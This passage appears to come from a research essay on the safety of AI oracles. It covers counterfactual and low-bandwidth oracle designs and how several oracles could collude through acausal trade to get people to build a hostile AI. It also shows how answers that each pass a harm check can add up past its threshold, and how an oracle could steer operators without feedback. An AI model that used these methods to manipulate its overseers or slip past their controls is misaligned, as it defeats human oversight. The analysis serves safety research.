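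Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew this as a chain of causes in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. An ordinary forecaster's answer affects the world, and the world determines its reward, so a self-fulfilling forecast can earn a high reward. A counterfactual oracle's reward depends instead on a version of the world in which nobody read the answer. Its answer therefore cannot affect its reward by changing the real world, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

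Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies whose profits, if nobody saw a forecast, would be the whole numbers from 25 down to 0. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. Publishing one changed the profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A small neural network that learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased unread came to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly. But its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after investors read a forecast of 6.

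An oracle scored on what happens after publication could have forecast 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is somewhat less accurate about the real world, but it has no reason to inflate its forecasts.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an erasure as randomly choosing an episode to train on. It quotes Christiano's argument that if a system can't tell which of its answers will become training data, good behaviour in training has to carry over to ordinary use. It also warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly while adjusting to a change in its questions.

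The design suits only questions whose answers a machine can score later, even if nobody has used them. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's reply. In the chip example, the bank could ask how likely the factory is to default, but the standards body wants a draft procedure, which no automated system can compare with the truth.

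Armstrong suggested a variant for answers that a person has to judge. The first reader is isolated, and the oracle's score depends on how that reader reacts. Designers make the oracle act as if it believed that a nuclear bomb would kill the reader before the reader could communicate with anyone. The oracle then has a reason to satisfy the reader but no reason to influence events outside the room. This isolation changes what the oracle can gain, whereas ordinary operator isolation changes only what operators can compare. The oracle might still flatter or mislead the reader for a better score.

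### Choosing from a short list

A low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. People always read the answer, but no answer on the list can persuade them to release the oracle. Its reward is also episodic, so its only goal is to maximize the reward for its current answer, not to affect the world afterward.

For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best over the next week. The reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the one the oracle named. This gives 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for the worst. An oracle with this reward gains nothing from a plan that would only produce results next year.

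The oracle can still steer within the week. If investors rush to buy whatever share it names, it may do better by naming one they will push up than by finding the one that would have won anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The list lets people ask some questions that they could not ask a counterfactual oracle. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, they could fund the one the oracle names and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did, by whatever measure they liked.

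Both designs need extra care when there is more than one oracle. Two low-bandwidth oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message, so Armstrong and O'Rourke would settle each oracle's reward before starting the next. When a counterfactual oracle's answer is erased, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might foresee this and forecast a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

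### How two oracles can reward each other

In 2019 Armstrong argued that oracles that take account of one another could defeat his designs even with these precautions. Suppose two counterfactual oracles each have their own random erasures, and each can send an honest message, x, or a manipulative message, y. If people read a y, they end up building a hostile AI. Without releasing either oracle from its box, this AI can take control of whatever the other oracle was forecasting and make that oracle's y the best possible answer.

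An oracle earns nothing when people read its message, so neither oracle gains from its own hostile AI, but each can gain from the other's. An oracle needs this help when an erasure hides its message, and with an erasure probability of 0.01, people have read the other oracle's message 99% of those times.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest forecast scores 0.8 on average because the future is uncertain. A manipulative message scores 1 if a hostile AI makes it come true, and 0 if erasures have hidden both messages and no hostile AI exists. If both oracles send the manipulative message y, each averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 when it is scored, compared with 0.8 if both are honest.

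Write h for the honest score, m for the score of a manipulative message with help and l for its score without help. The trade then pays when

(1 − ε)(m − h) > ε(h − l)

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.198 and the right side is 0.008. Lowering the erasure probability ε makes the system more useful to people, but it also makes the trade more attractive to the oracles, because the case in which neither has readers becomes less likely.

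Armstrong acknowledged that the message works only if the hostile AI appears in time to affect the score, and thought the chance of this was not very high at first. A participant in the discussion suggested an easier version, in which the message persuades people to reward every oracle that sends one like it. That would take less ability, so the problem might appear early in the development of oracles.

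Designers who run all the oracles can defend against this trade simply by using one random draw for all of them, so that an erasure hides every answer at once. Then no oracle has readers while another's reward is at stake, so the oracles have nothing to trade. A company running twenty copies for twenty operators could easily do this. With separate draws, whenever an erasure hid one copy's answer, at least one of the other nineteen copies would almost certainly have a reader.

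Armstrong worries that the oracle also has to be sure of the arrangement. If it suspects that somebody else runs an oracle, it can describe a hostile AI that will search for other oracles and reward those that would have done the same. Others pointed out that even a single oracle could have a trading partner, because a future hostile AI could commit to rewarding an oracle whose forecasts lead people to build it.

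### Causal and functional reasoning

Whether the oracles would make this trade depends on their decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects and treats other agents' choices as beyond its control. An agent following functional decision theory chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in its copies and in accurate predictions of it.

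Causal and functional decision theory recommend different actions when Christiano's cookie thieves meet only once, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Thieves who follow causal decision theory stop each other's thefts, while those who follow functional decision theory let each other steal if they know that they reason alike. *Acausal trade* uses its title as the name for deals of this kind, in which each agent predicts what the other wants and does it without any contact.

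Functional decision theory has had a difficult reception among philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the theory is wrong and reports having refereed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper. This matters less for oracle safety than it might seem, because a capable system could reason this way even if the theory is wrong.

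Armstrong expects two causal oracles to stay honest, because each takes the other's honest message as given and the best reply to an honest message is an honest one. However, the best reply to a manipulative message is another manipulative message, because the hostile AI will reward only that kind. Two causal oracles are therefore safe only as long as each expects the other to be honest.

A functional oracle can exploit this by committing itself to sending y before the causal oracle decides, provided the two know each other's code. The causal oracle works out that this has happened and sends y too, since that now earns more. The functional oracle doesn't have to move first if the causal oracle can predict what it will do. The causal oracle has no similar way to commit itself to refusing. Armstrong considers this arrangement closer to a trade than to extortion because both oracles gain, although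 people lose.

Building only causal oracles would therefore not be enough unless the same designers controlled every oracle, because another group's oracle might reason differently or run under weaker security.

### A repair that refuses every deal

Armstrong proposed an oracle that can't take part in such deals. It uses what he called anti-functional decision theory (AFDT). First, the oracle supposes that it will give some default answer, such as a blank page. It reasons as an agent using functional decision theory would, so it assumes that its copies will also give a blank page and that anyone predicting it will expect one. Then it holds those assumptions fixed and uses causal reasoning to choose its own best answer.

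In the example, the second oracle gains nothing from a partner that sends a blank page, so it sends x. The first oracle's best reply to x is also x. It never considers what it could get in return for a manipulative message, so the deal can't start.

A partner might pretend that it would send y no matter what, and an AFDT oracle that believed this would send y as well. To avoid this, the oracle has to notice that the partner gains nothing by sending y to someone who replies with a blank. It also has to notice if some earlier system built the partner to send only y, to create the same pressure. One reader raised a more basic objection, that supposing you will send a blank doesn't mean the other oracle knows you will.

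The repair also has drawbacks. An AFDT oracle assumes that its partner is responding to a blank, when the partner is actually responding to what the oracle will send. It would defect against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both would do better by cooperating. Armstrong concludes that such an agent would have an incentive to replace itself with one that reasons better, so designers would have to check that training or self-modification had not removed the rule.

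*"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes a copy in the next universe, which an agent will never meet, from a copy in the next room, with which it interacts after both have decided. A simpler way of breaking deals works only for the copy in the next universe. It fails for twenty copies whose answers all reach the same chip market, because they too interact after deciding.

### Answering in turn or all at once

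Low-bandwidth oracles care about the world in which people read their answers, so they can collude through ordinary cause and effect. Suppose each oracle sees the answers given before its own. The first gives an answer that is harmless alone, expecting the second to see it and add the next piece, and so on until the pieces lead people to build a hostile AI. If that AI will reward all the oracles before their episodes end, each one has a reason to play its part. Counterfactual oracles have no such reason, because the hostile AI would exist only if people read their answers, and in that case the oracles earn nothing.

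If low-bandwidth oracles all answer at once and in isolation, none can build on another's answer. Armstrong's results then match those for counterfactual oracles.

| | All causal | All functional | Causal and functional | Causal and AFDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracles | Safe | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe |
| Low-bandwidth oracles answering at once | Safe | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe |
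| Low-bandwidth oracles that see earlier answers | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

A reset can move a group of low-bandwidth oracles from the bottom row to the middle one, but only if later questions don't contain the earlier answers. If the standards body pastes the laboratory's list of compounds into its request, the copy drafting the test can build on that list as if it had never lost its memory. Operator isolation helps prevent this because operators can't quote an answer they haven't seen, though they may still pass on the same information from a published result.

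Even with a perfect reset, the safety of the middle row depends on how the copies reason. Copies of one model will probably all reason the same way, and if their reasoning is functional, the reset has removed only one of two routes to collusion.

Armstrong also counts oracles as safe if their episodes never overlap, so that each oracle has collected its reward before the next one starts. This is practical for questions about next week's share prices, but twenty questions that each look a year ahead would take twenty years to run one after another.

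### Forecasts that feed each other

Erasure can fail even if the oracles never reason about one another. A participant in a discussion of the design imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market, using their own random draws. When an erasure hides one forecast, traders still read the others. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the other forecasts have shifted.

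The rule from the 26-company experiment shows roughly how large the shift could be. Suppose two identical oracles forecast the profit of the company that would make 6 without a forecast, and each forecast has a 0.01 probability of erasure. When one forecast is erased, the other is still public 99 percent of the time, so the average profit is 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6, where o is the other oracle's forecast. Each oracle learns to forecast this average, and the two settle at about 10.4, which is almost the full inflated forecast. This happens although neither oracle ever learned from a case that its own forecast had influenced. A single counterfactual oracle would forecast 6, and so would these two if one shared draw decided erasure for both.

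Another participant described a stranger case, with one oracle that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields. Neither has any goals, and each simulates the world as it would be without its own forecast and reports the result. Suppose the digits of both forecasts spell out the code of the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people read the share price forecast, which releases the hostile AI, and the AI manages the world's farms so that the yields spell out its code again. The crop oracle reports those yields accurately. In the price oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast, and the AI it releases manipulates share prices in the same way.

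The forecasts support each other, and causal reasoning or a short-term reward can't prevent this because neither oracle is choosing anything. But the example shows only that such a loop would be consistent, and a pair of ordinary forecasts is consistent too. It doesn't explain why the predictors would produce the loop instead. The loop also requires forecasts long enough to contain a program, and someone who runs that program.

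The same participant proposed a solution using logical counterfactuals, in which the oracle predicts what would follow if its own algorithm produced no output wherever anyone ran it. The crop oracle would then simulate a price oracle that is itself simulating a world without the crop oracle's output. That leaves the price oracle alone, and a single counterfactual oracle is supposedly safe. A third oracle could likewise assume that it produces no output, which leaves only a safe pair, and the argument extends to any number of oracles.

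This supposition is hard to define precisely. The participant compared it to simulating a world in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi gives a 7, so that the mathematics books in that world print a 7 too. The oracle would have to find every process in its simulation that amounts to its own algorithm, including another oracle's rough model of it. Nobody in the discussion could define which processes those are.

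### Telling an oracle which box it is in

AFDT works only if the oracle knows which oracle it is. If it doesn't, even causal reasoning starts to resemble functional reasoning, because the oracle asks which policy would be best for all the copies it might be. Armstrong thought this would be easy to fix by telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that it should behave as if this were true even if it isn't.

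A critic asked what makes "this box" special. A distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle with the same input, and the instruction would then apply equally well to the simulated box. Armstrong suggested having the oracle assign zero probability to worlds in which it is a simulation. The critic replied that this works only if designers can build that assumption into the oracle. If they train a large model to answer questions in general, stating the assumption in the question doesn't determine what probability the model assigns to being in a simulation, and the simulation can include the same statement.

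The simulation scenario is unlikely, but resetting an oracle raises a milder form of the problem. A fresh copy can identify itself only by the question it is given, and ten other copies may be answering the same question. A designer who resets an oracle to stop it from planning may therefore make it more inclined to choose on behalf of all its copies.

### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

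Armstrong's designs start with an AI that seeks rewards and try to ensure that steering earns it no extra reward. Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant never to acquire any preference about the world. It learns from a fixed set of data and is not rewarded in training for anything that happens after it answers. Each question goes to a fresh instance, so the same question always gets the same answer.

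The proposal applies the counterfactual idea to the question instead of the reward. A user can ask how likely an event is on the assumption that the answer will be deleted before it affects anything. This works only if the assumption is consistent with what the system knows. If the system gives it zero probability, any answer is mathematically valid, and a system with a hidden goal could exploit that freedom. A second instance would therefore check whether releasing the first one's answer might do harm.

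The 2025 proposal also gives a reason to expect no hidden goals. The system favours short explanations of its data, and every extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation that needs ten extra bits to include a hidden goal starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same explanation without one.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to pursue the idea, has since developed it further. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for one component, a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. The predictor's training data distinguish "someone wrote that X"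 from "X", so that it learns to explain people's goals without copying them. Developers are not allowed to reward a version of the predictor, or prefer it to another, because of what its answers would bring about.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem caps the chance of training a dangerous predictor at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many errors that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors.

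They illustrate this with a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. In the chip example, a single preference slants all twenty answers, so the slants are not independent. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument then depends on R and C, which nobody can compute directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not show that R is small.

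Even a predictor that passed every test could meet only some of the twenty operators' requests. The bank can use a probability of default, but the university wants a course and the standards body wants a draft. In this scheme, other software, possibly an ordinary untrusted AI agent, would write the course and the draft, and the predictor would check them for harm. The question of motive then applies to that software. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and controls on what the AI can do.

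The formal argument also covers only one predictor and leaves several interacting predictors to future work, so it does not cover the loop between share prices and crop yields. A question could stipulate that the predictor gives no answers to anyone, which might break a loop among its own copies, but another developer's oracle would still be answering.

The harm check can also miss harm that builds up through many small effects. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds it if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose designers name the favoured chip's dominance as the harm and set the threshold at 0.05. An answer that multiplies the odds by 1.05 raises the log-odds by about 0.049, so it passes. Twenty such answers raise the log-odds by about 0.98 in total, enough to double the chip's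 chance of dominance, as before.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that releases that are acceptable individually could together have a larger effect, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. With a total of 0.2 for twenty answers, each could add at most 0.01, and the system would withhold every answer that leaned as far as these do. Fixed shares require a limit on the number of answers. A running total would be more flexible, but some part of the system would have to keep track of all twenty answers, even though no operator sees more than one.

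## Can an oracle steer people whose actions it never sees?

An oracle's motive matters less if the oracle lacks the means to act on it. Suppose the oracle in the chip example does want one chip to win, and its designers have cut off all feedback. The oracle then has to choose each answer without learning what operators did with its earlier ones.

Engineers call steering without feedback open-loop control. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whether the room is hot or cold. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature before switching the heater on or off. The timer keeps a room comfortable as long as the weather is steady and nobody leaves a window open. Drexler lists hidden decisions among the conditions that disrupt a joint plan, while Yudkowsky expects a capable enough system to have learned beforehand how people behave.

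### How much feedback can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what feedback is worth. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A controller makes progress, in this sense, when it leaves the state of the system less uncertain than before. The theorem is

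ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the action the controller chooses. ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is the fall in entropy that the controller achieves with feedback, and ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest fall it could achieve blind, using the same set of actions. I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|C), where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. For a blind controller this information is zero, because its action is independent of the state. Each bit that a controller learns can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

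The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller that has made an observation as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possibilities. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the action that follows can reduce it further by no more than a blind action could. Because the observation changes the probabilities the controller faces, the paper defines ΔH<sub>open</sub> as the largest reduction in uncertainty a blind action can achieve across all possible starting probabilities.

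Their simplest example is a single bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller wants it to be 0 but can only keep it or flip it. If the controller can't see the bit, either action leaves the chances at fifty-fifty, so ΔH<sub>open</sub> is zero. If it looks first, it keeps a 0 and flips a 1, and the bit always ends at 0. It has learned one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could set the bit to 0 regardless of its previous value would get the same result without looking.

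Most of an oracle's answers are closer to setting a bit to a chosen value than to flipping it. If an oracle says "Use this compound," a laboratory that follows the advice will end up using that compound, whatever it used before. "Switch to the other compound" helps only if the oracle knows which one the laboratory uses now. An oracle that can name the outcome it wants therefore has much less need to know what people were doing before.

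Even a weak clue about an operator could be useful, because partial information still improves control. If the controller misreads the bit 10 percent of the time, it learns about 0.53 bits, and the bit ends at 0 in 90 percent of cases. If it misreads the bit 25 percent of the time, it learns only 0.19 bits but succeeds in 75 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent when it has no information.

The theorem limits how far a controller can reduce uncertainty, which is different from how often it gets the outcome it wants. Suppose the controller wants the bit to be 0 and knows it is 1 with probability 0.9. Flipping the bit without looking raises the chance of a 0 from 10 to 90 percent but leaves the entropy unchanged. Feedback would add only the last 10 percentage points. An oracle that already knows how likely people are to respond in each way can therefore steer them a good deal without feedback,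 so the accuracy of that knowledge matters.

### When small differences grow

Touchette and Lloyd's other example is a system that defeats blind control. It follows the rule

x<sub>n+1</sub> = r x<sub>n</sub>(1 − x<sub>n</sub>)

where x is a number between 0 and 1 and r is a fixed setting. When r is 3.7825, x jumps around without ever settling or repeating. There is one balance point, at about 0.7356, where x would stay forever, but the slightest deviation from it grows. The controller wants to hold x near this point and can only make small adjustments to r.

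The controller succeeds when it has feedback. In a simulation, it measured how far x was from the balance point at each step and adjusted r in proportion. This kept x close to the point for a hundred steps, and x began to wander again as soon as the controller was switched off.

Without feedback, the controller always fails, because every adjustment available to it leaves the system chaotic. A small uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average, and the controller can at best pick the adjustment under which uncertainty grows most slowly. ΔH<sub>open</sub> is therefore about −0.59 bits per step, so the controller must learn at least 0.59 bits per step just to stop its uncertainty from growing.

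The result depends on which actions the controller can take. If it could set r to 2.5, x would move towards 0.6 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1 or 0.3, x is within 0.002 of 0.6 after six steps. The controller would not need to observe x to do this.

Blind steering works where many starting points already lead to the same outcome, and fails where small differences grow. For example, manufacturers, insurers and programmers adapt to a published standard even if they began with different preferences, so an oracle that gets a favourable test into the standard doesn't have to follow each of them afterwards. The chip's price on a particular day next year is closer to the second case, since a factory fire or a rumour could change it.

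How easily a contest between two chips can be swayed depends on how close it is. When one chip is well ahead, buyers tend to choose it because others have, and its lead grows without further help. When the two are nearly level, minor events can decide the winner. An oracle without feedback can't tell whether the contest is close, so it can't save its effort for the moment when a small push would matter most. It has to push steadily, which wastes some of the effort.

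### Plans that need everyone

The cost of blindness also depends on how many operators a plan needs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of twenty operators acts as the oracle predicted with probability 0.9, and that their actions are independent. A plan that needs all twenty succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. A plan that needs any fifteen of them succeeds with probability

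Σ<sub>k=15</sub><sup>20</sup> (20 choose k) × 0.9<sup>k</sup> × 0.1<sup>20−k</sup>

which is about 99 percent. The same formula gives the results for less predictable operators.

| Chance that each operator acts as predicted | Plan needs all twenty | Plan needs any fifteen | Plan needs any twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 62% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 13% | 60% |

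Denying feedback to an oracle does far more to stop intricate plans than broad, redundant ones. Suppose the oracle could see which operators had failed to act as predicted and try once more with each, again with a 0.9 chance of success. Each operator would then act as predicted with probability 0.99, and the plan that needs all twenty would succeed 82 percent of the time instead of 12. The plan that needs only fifteen was already almost certain to succeed, so feedback could hardly improve it.

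The leaning answers in the chip example need even less, because they have no threshold to reach. The chip still gains if several operators ignore their answers. This assumes reassembly, since the separate effects have to combine somewhere in the market.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the plans' chances of success change without it. If the only possible cause of failure is a recession, which has a 10 percent chance of happening and would make all twenty operators cancel their projects, each operator still acts as predicted with probability 0.9, but both plans now succeed 90 percent of the time. Shared shocks therefore make the intricate plan much more likely to work and the redundant plan somewhat less likely. An oracle without feedback would also miss such shocks, so in a recession it would go on giving answers suited to a boom.

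### Predicting how groups respond

Experiments can help determine how close real predictions come to 0.9. Researchers have tested whether language models can forecast the behaviour of people they have never observed, mostly by having a model answer survey questions as the respondents would.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of model predictions with experiments on representative samples. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans and the messages and questions that real participants had seen, then compared the simulated answers of people shown different messages. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about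 as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier working paper on a slightly different version of the collection, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorised.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist who reviewed the *Nature* version of the study, notes that the model's estimates were about twice the real size. This error would matter to an oracle that needed a precise total, but it matters less to one that only has to rank several accurate answers and choose between them. Bickley also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. He warns that a model that refuses to write such posts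 could still pick out the most effective ones from an existing set. An oracle that leans toward one outcome does much the same when it picks from a set of equally good answers.

The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. These studies included field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built a system to forecast the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer*, a later paper on language models in research, reports that the system was right about 78 percent of the time across 276 field experiments in economics.

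Language models simulate people less accurately when the effect of one influence depends on another. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 published psychology experiments with three language models in place of people. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, such as a message making people more generous, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, such as the message working on one kind of person and not on another. Plans whose parts have to fit together, like the one with the cooling compound, rely on interactions, so this weakness affects the kind of plan that already suffers most when the oracle can't see people's actions.

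GPT-4 and the other models in these studies are now old, but newer models are not always better. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, compared recent general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with Chiron, a smaller model they trained on records of human behaviour. They tested the models on 15 experiments that were not in Chiron's training data. Chiron predicted the direction of an effect correctly in 90.5 percent of 42 comparisons, and the other models did so in 79 to 83 percent.

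The models differed much more in how well they judged the size of effects. Ye and colleagues measured size as the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Chiron's average error was 0.22, while the three leading general-purpose models had errors between 1.25 and 3.90. The model from which Chiron was built also beat the leading models, with an error of 0.80 before this training. Ye and colleagues attribute the leading models' larger errors to the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, which they say also makes the simulated people too similar. When answers within a group vary so little, even a small gap between groups counts as a large effect.

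This is a weakness in how models imitate a crowd when prompted to, and it doesn't show how much they know about people. A small amount of specialised training removed most of the error, so operators should not count on an oracle remaining bad at this.

### Predicting one particular person

The evidence is less favourable to the oracle when it has to predict an individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 preregistered studies and compared people's responses with those of their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

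Hundreds of answers about a person improved the twins' predictions very little. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and near misses earn partial credit. The model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins did better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones was still only about 0.20, compared with about 0.15 from demographics alone.

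Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, found something similar with social media. They asked 1,511 people in Serbia how they would react to 56 posts, and had 27 models predict each person's reactions from a description of that person. The models were right 70.7 percent of the time, but according to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, always guessing the most common reaction would have scored about 79.3 percent. On a stricter measure, where 0 means useless predictions and 1 means perfect ones, the models scored 0.29 at telling likes from dislikes, and a conventional text classifier scored 0.36.

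Chiron is better at this too, but far from reliable. Ye and colleagues gave it some of a person's questionnaire answers or writing and asked it to predict answers they had withheld. It averaged 50 percent accuracy across 29 areas of behaviour, against 39 to 42 percent for the leading general-purpose models. Many of the questions offered four or more options, so 50 percent is well above chance. Its score fell to 39 percent in four areas that the researchers had left out of its prediction training.

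None of these figures can replace the 0.9 in the calculation. Survey participants have no particular reason to do what a model suggests, whereas an operator has asked for an answer and intends to use it. A standards body that requests a draft, for example, will probably start from that draft. The oracle can also choose which operators to try to influence, and it may favour those whose responses are easy to predict. But a draft also passes through committees and lawyers, and none of the studies tracked a decision through that kind of review.

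People's own inconsistency gives a rough ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict them. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier test in which the same digital twins were 72 percent accurate. That was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again, so people's own accuracy was about 82 percent. A person who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, at random, will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup>, which is also 82 percent. Nobody could predict such a person correctly more than 90 percent of the time without knowing something new about the occasion.

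Together, the studies suggest that an oracle without feedback could predict how a typical insurer responds to a set of temperature bands much better than it could predict what one laboratory will do in March. A broad plan depends mostly on predicting typical responses.

### What chaos denies to a better predictor

In a chaotic system, an oracle far more capable than today's models would presumably make better predictions, but only by a surprisingly small margin. Suppose a forecaster knows Touchette and Lloyd's rule perfectly and has measured x to within one part in a million. The error grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so after roughly 34 steps it is as large as the whole range of x and the forecast is useless. Measuring x a million times more precisely makes the forecast last for about 68 steps.

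Greater intelligence doesn't help with this, because the forecaster already has the right rule and makes no arithmetic mistakes. It lacks information about the starting state, and it needs more of that information the further ahead it looks. An oracle that receives only a question from each operator is poorly placed to get it.

The argument has less force against a plan that only tries to change the odds. When Touchette and Lloyd let about 10,000 simulated trajectories run without control, the trajectories spread out until they nearly filled the range. After that, the share of trajectories in each part of the range stayed steady, even though nobody could say where any one trajectory would be at a given step. Similarly, a forecaster can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

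An oracle might therefore be able to raise a chip's chance of becoming the standard without being able to predict when that would happen or which buyers would cause it. Chaos is a much better defence against plans that need a specific person to make a specific decision on a set date. It's also unclear how much of the relevant behaviour is chaotic. Nobody has measured how fast small differences grow in a market for computer chips, and the institutions involved exist partly to damp them. For example, a standards body takes years over its decisions so that a brief problem affecting one member doesn't determine the result.

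The oracle's inability to see what people do protects them better against its long-term aims than against a preference about next year's standard. If it wants a particular company to dominate computing in thirty years, slanting its answers today might help or hurt that company, and it may have no way of telling which.

### What later questions give away

All of this assumes that the oracle receives no feedback, but operators' questions can contain some. In the plan with the cooling compound, for example, the copy drafting the test has to match another copy's random choice. Identifying one compound out of 200 takes log<sub>2</sub> 200, or about 7.6 bits. If the standards body happens to mention something that narrows the field to ten, it gives away about 4.3 of those bits, and the chance of a match rises from one in 200 to one in ten.

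Repeated leaks add up only if each one contains something new. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, describe an extension of this theory to controllers that act many times. The uncertainty that such a controller can remove at step k is limited by

I(X<sub>k</sub>; C<sub>k</sub> | C<sub>k−1</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>)

which is the information in its latest observation beyond what its earlier actions already reflected. If five operators in a row mention that laboratories have switched to a certain compound, an oracle with a memory learns that fact once.

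After a reset, the fact helps only the copies whose questions mention it. An operator who leaks one piece of news to one copy does little harm. But if the news is common knowledge in the industry and all twenty operators include it as background, every copy has it, and the reset loses much of its value.

There is some evidence that knowing a little about a particular situation makes people's behavior in it much easier to predict. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On entirely new experiments, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 percent better than before the training. When they trained a model on some versions of an experiment and tested it on others, the improvement was 71 percent.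 An oracle that learned how a few insurers had responded to its earlier gradings might likewise become much better at predicting how the other insurers would respond.

Operators could reduce these leaks by leaving out background, but the oracle often needs it to give a useful answer. A university can't get a good course outline without describing its current course, and that description may show whether it adopted the oracle's last outline. Even the decision to ask is informative, as when a standards body requests a revision of a draft and so reveals that it didn't throw the draft away.

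Retraining can also give the oracle feedback, though more slowly. If developers update it with recent text, that text will include the laboratory's published results, the insurer's prices and news of which chip is ahead. The new version can learn from these how the old version's answers turned out, even if no operator ever reports back. Designers who want to withhold feedback would have to filter that material out or keep using an oracle whose knowledge grows out of date.

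## Can answers that are harmless apart combine into something harmful?

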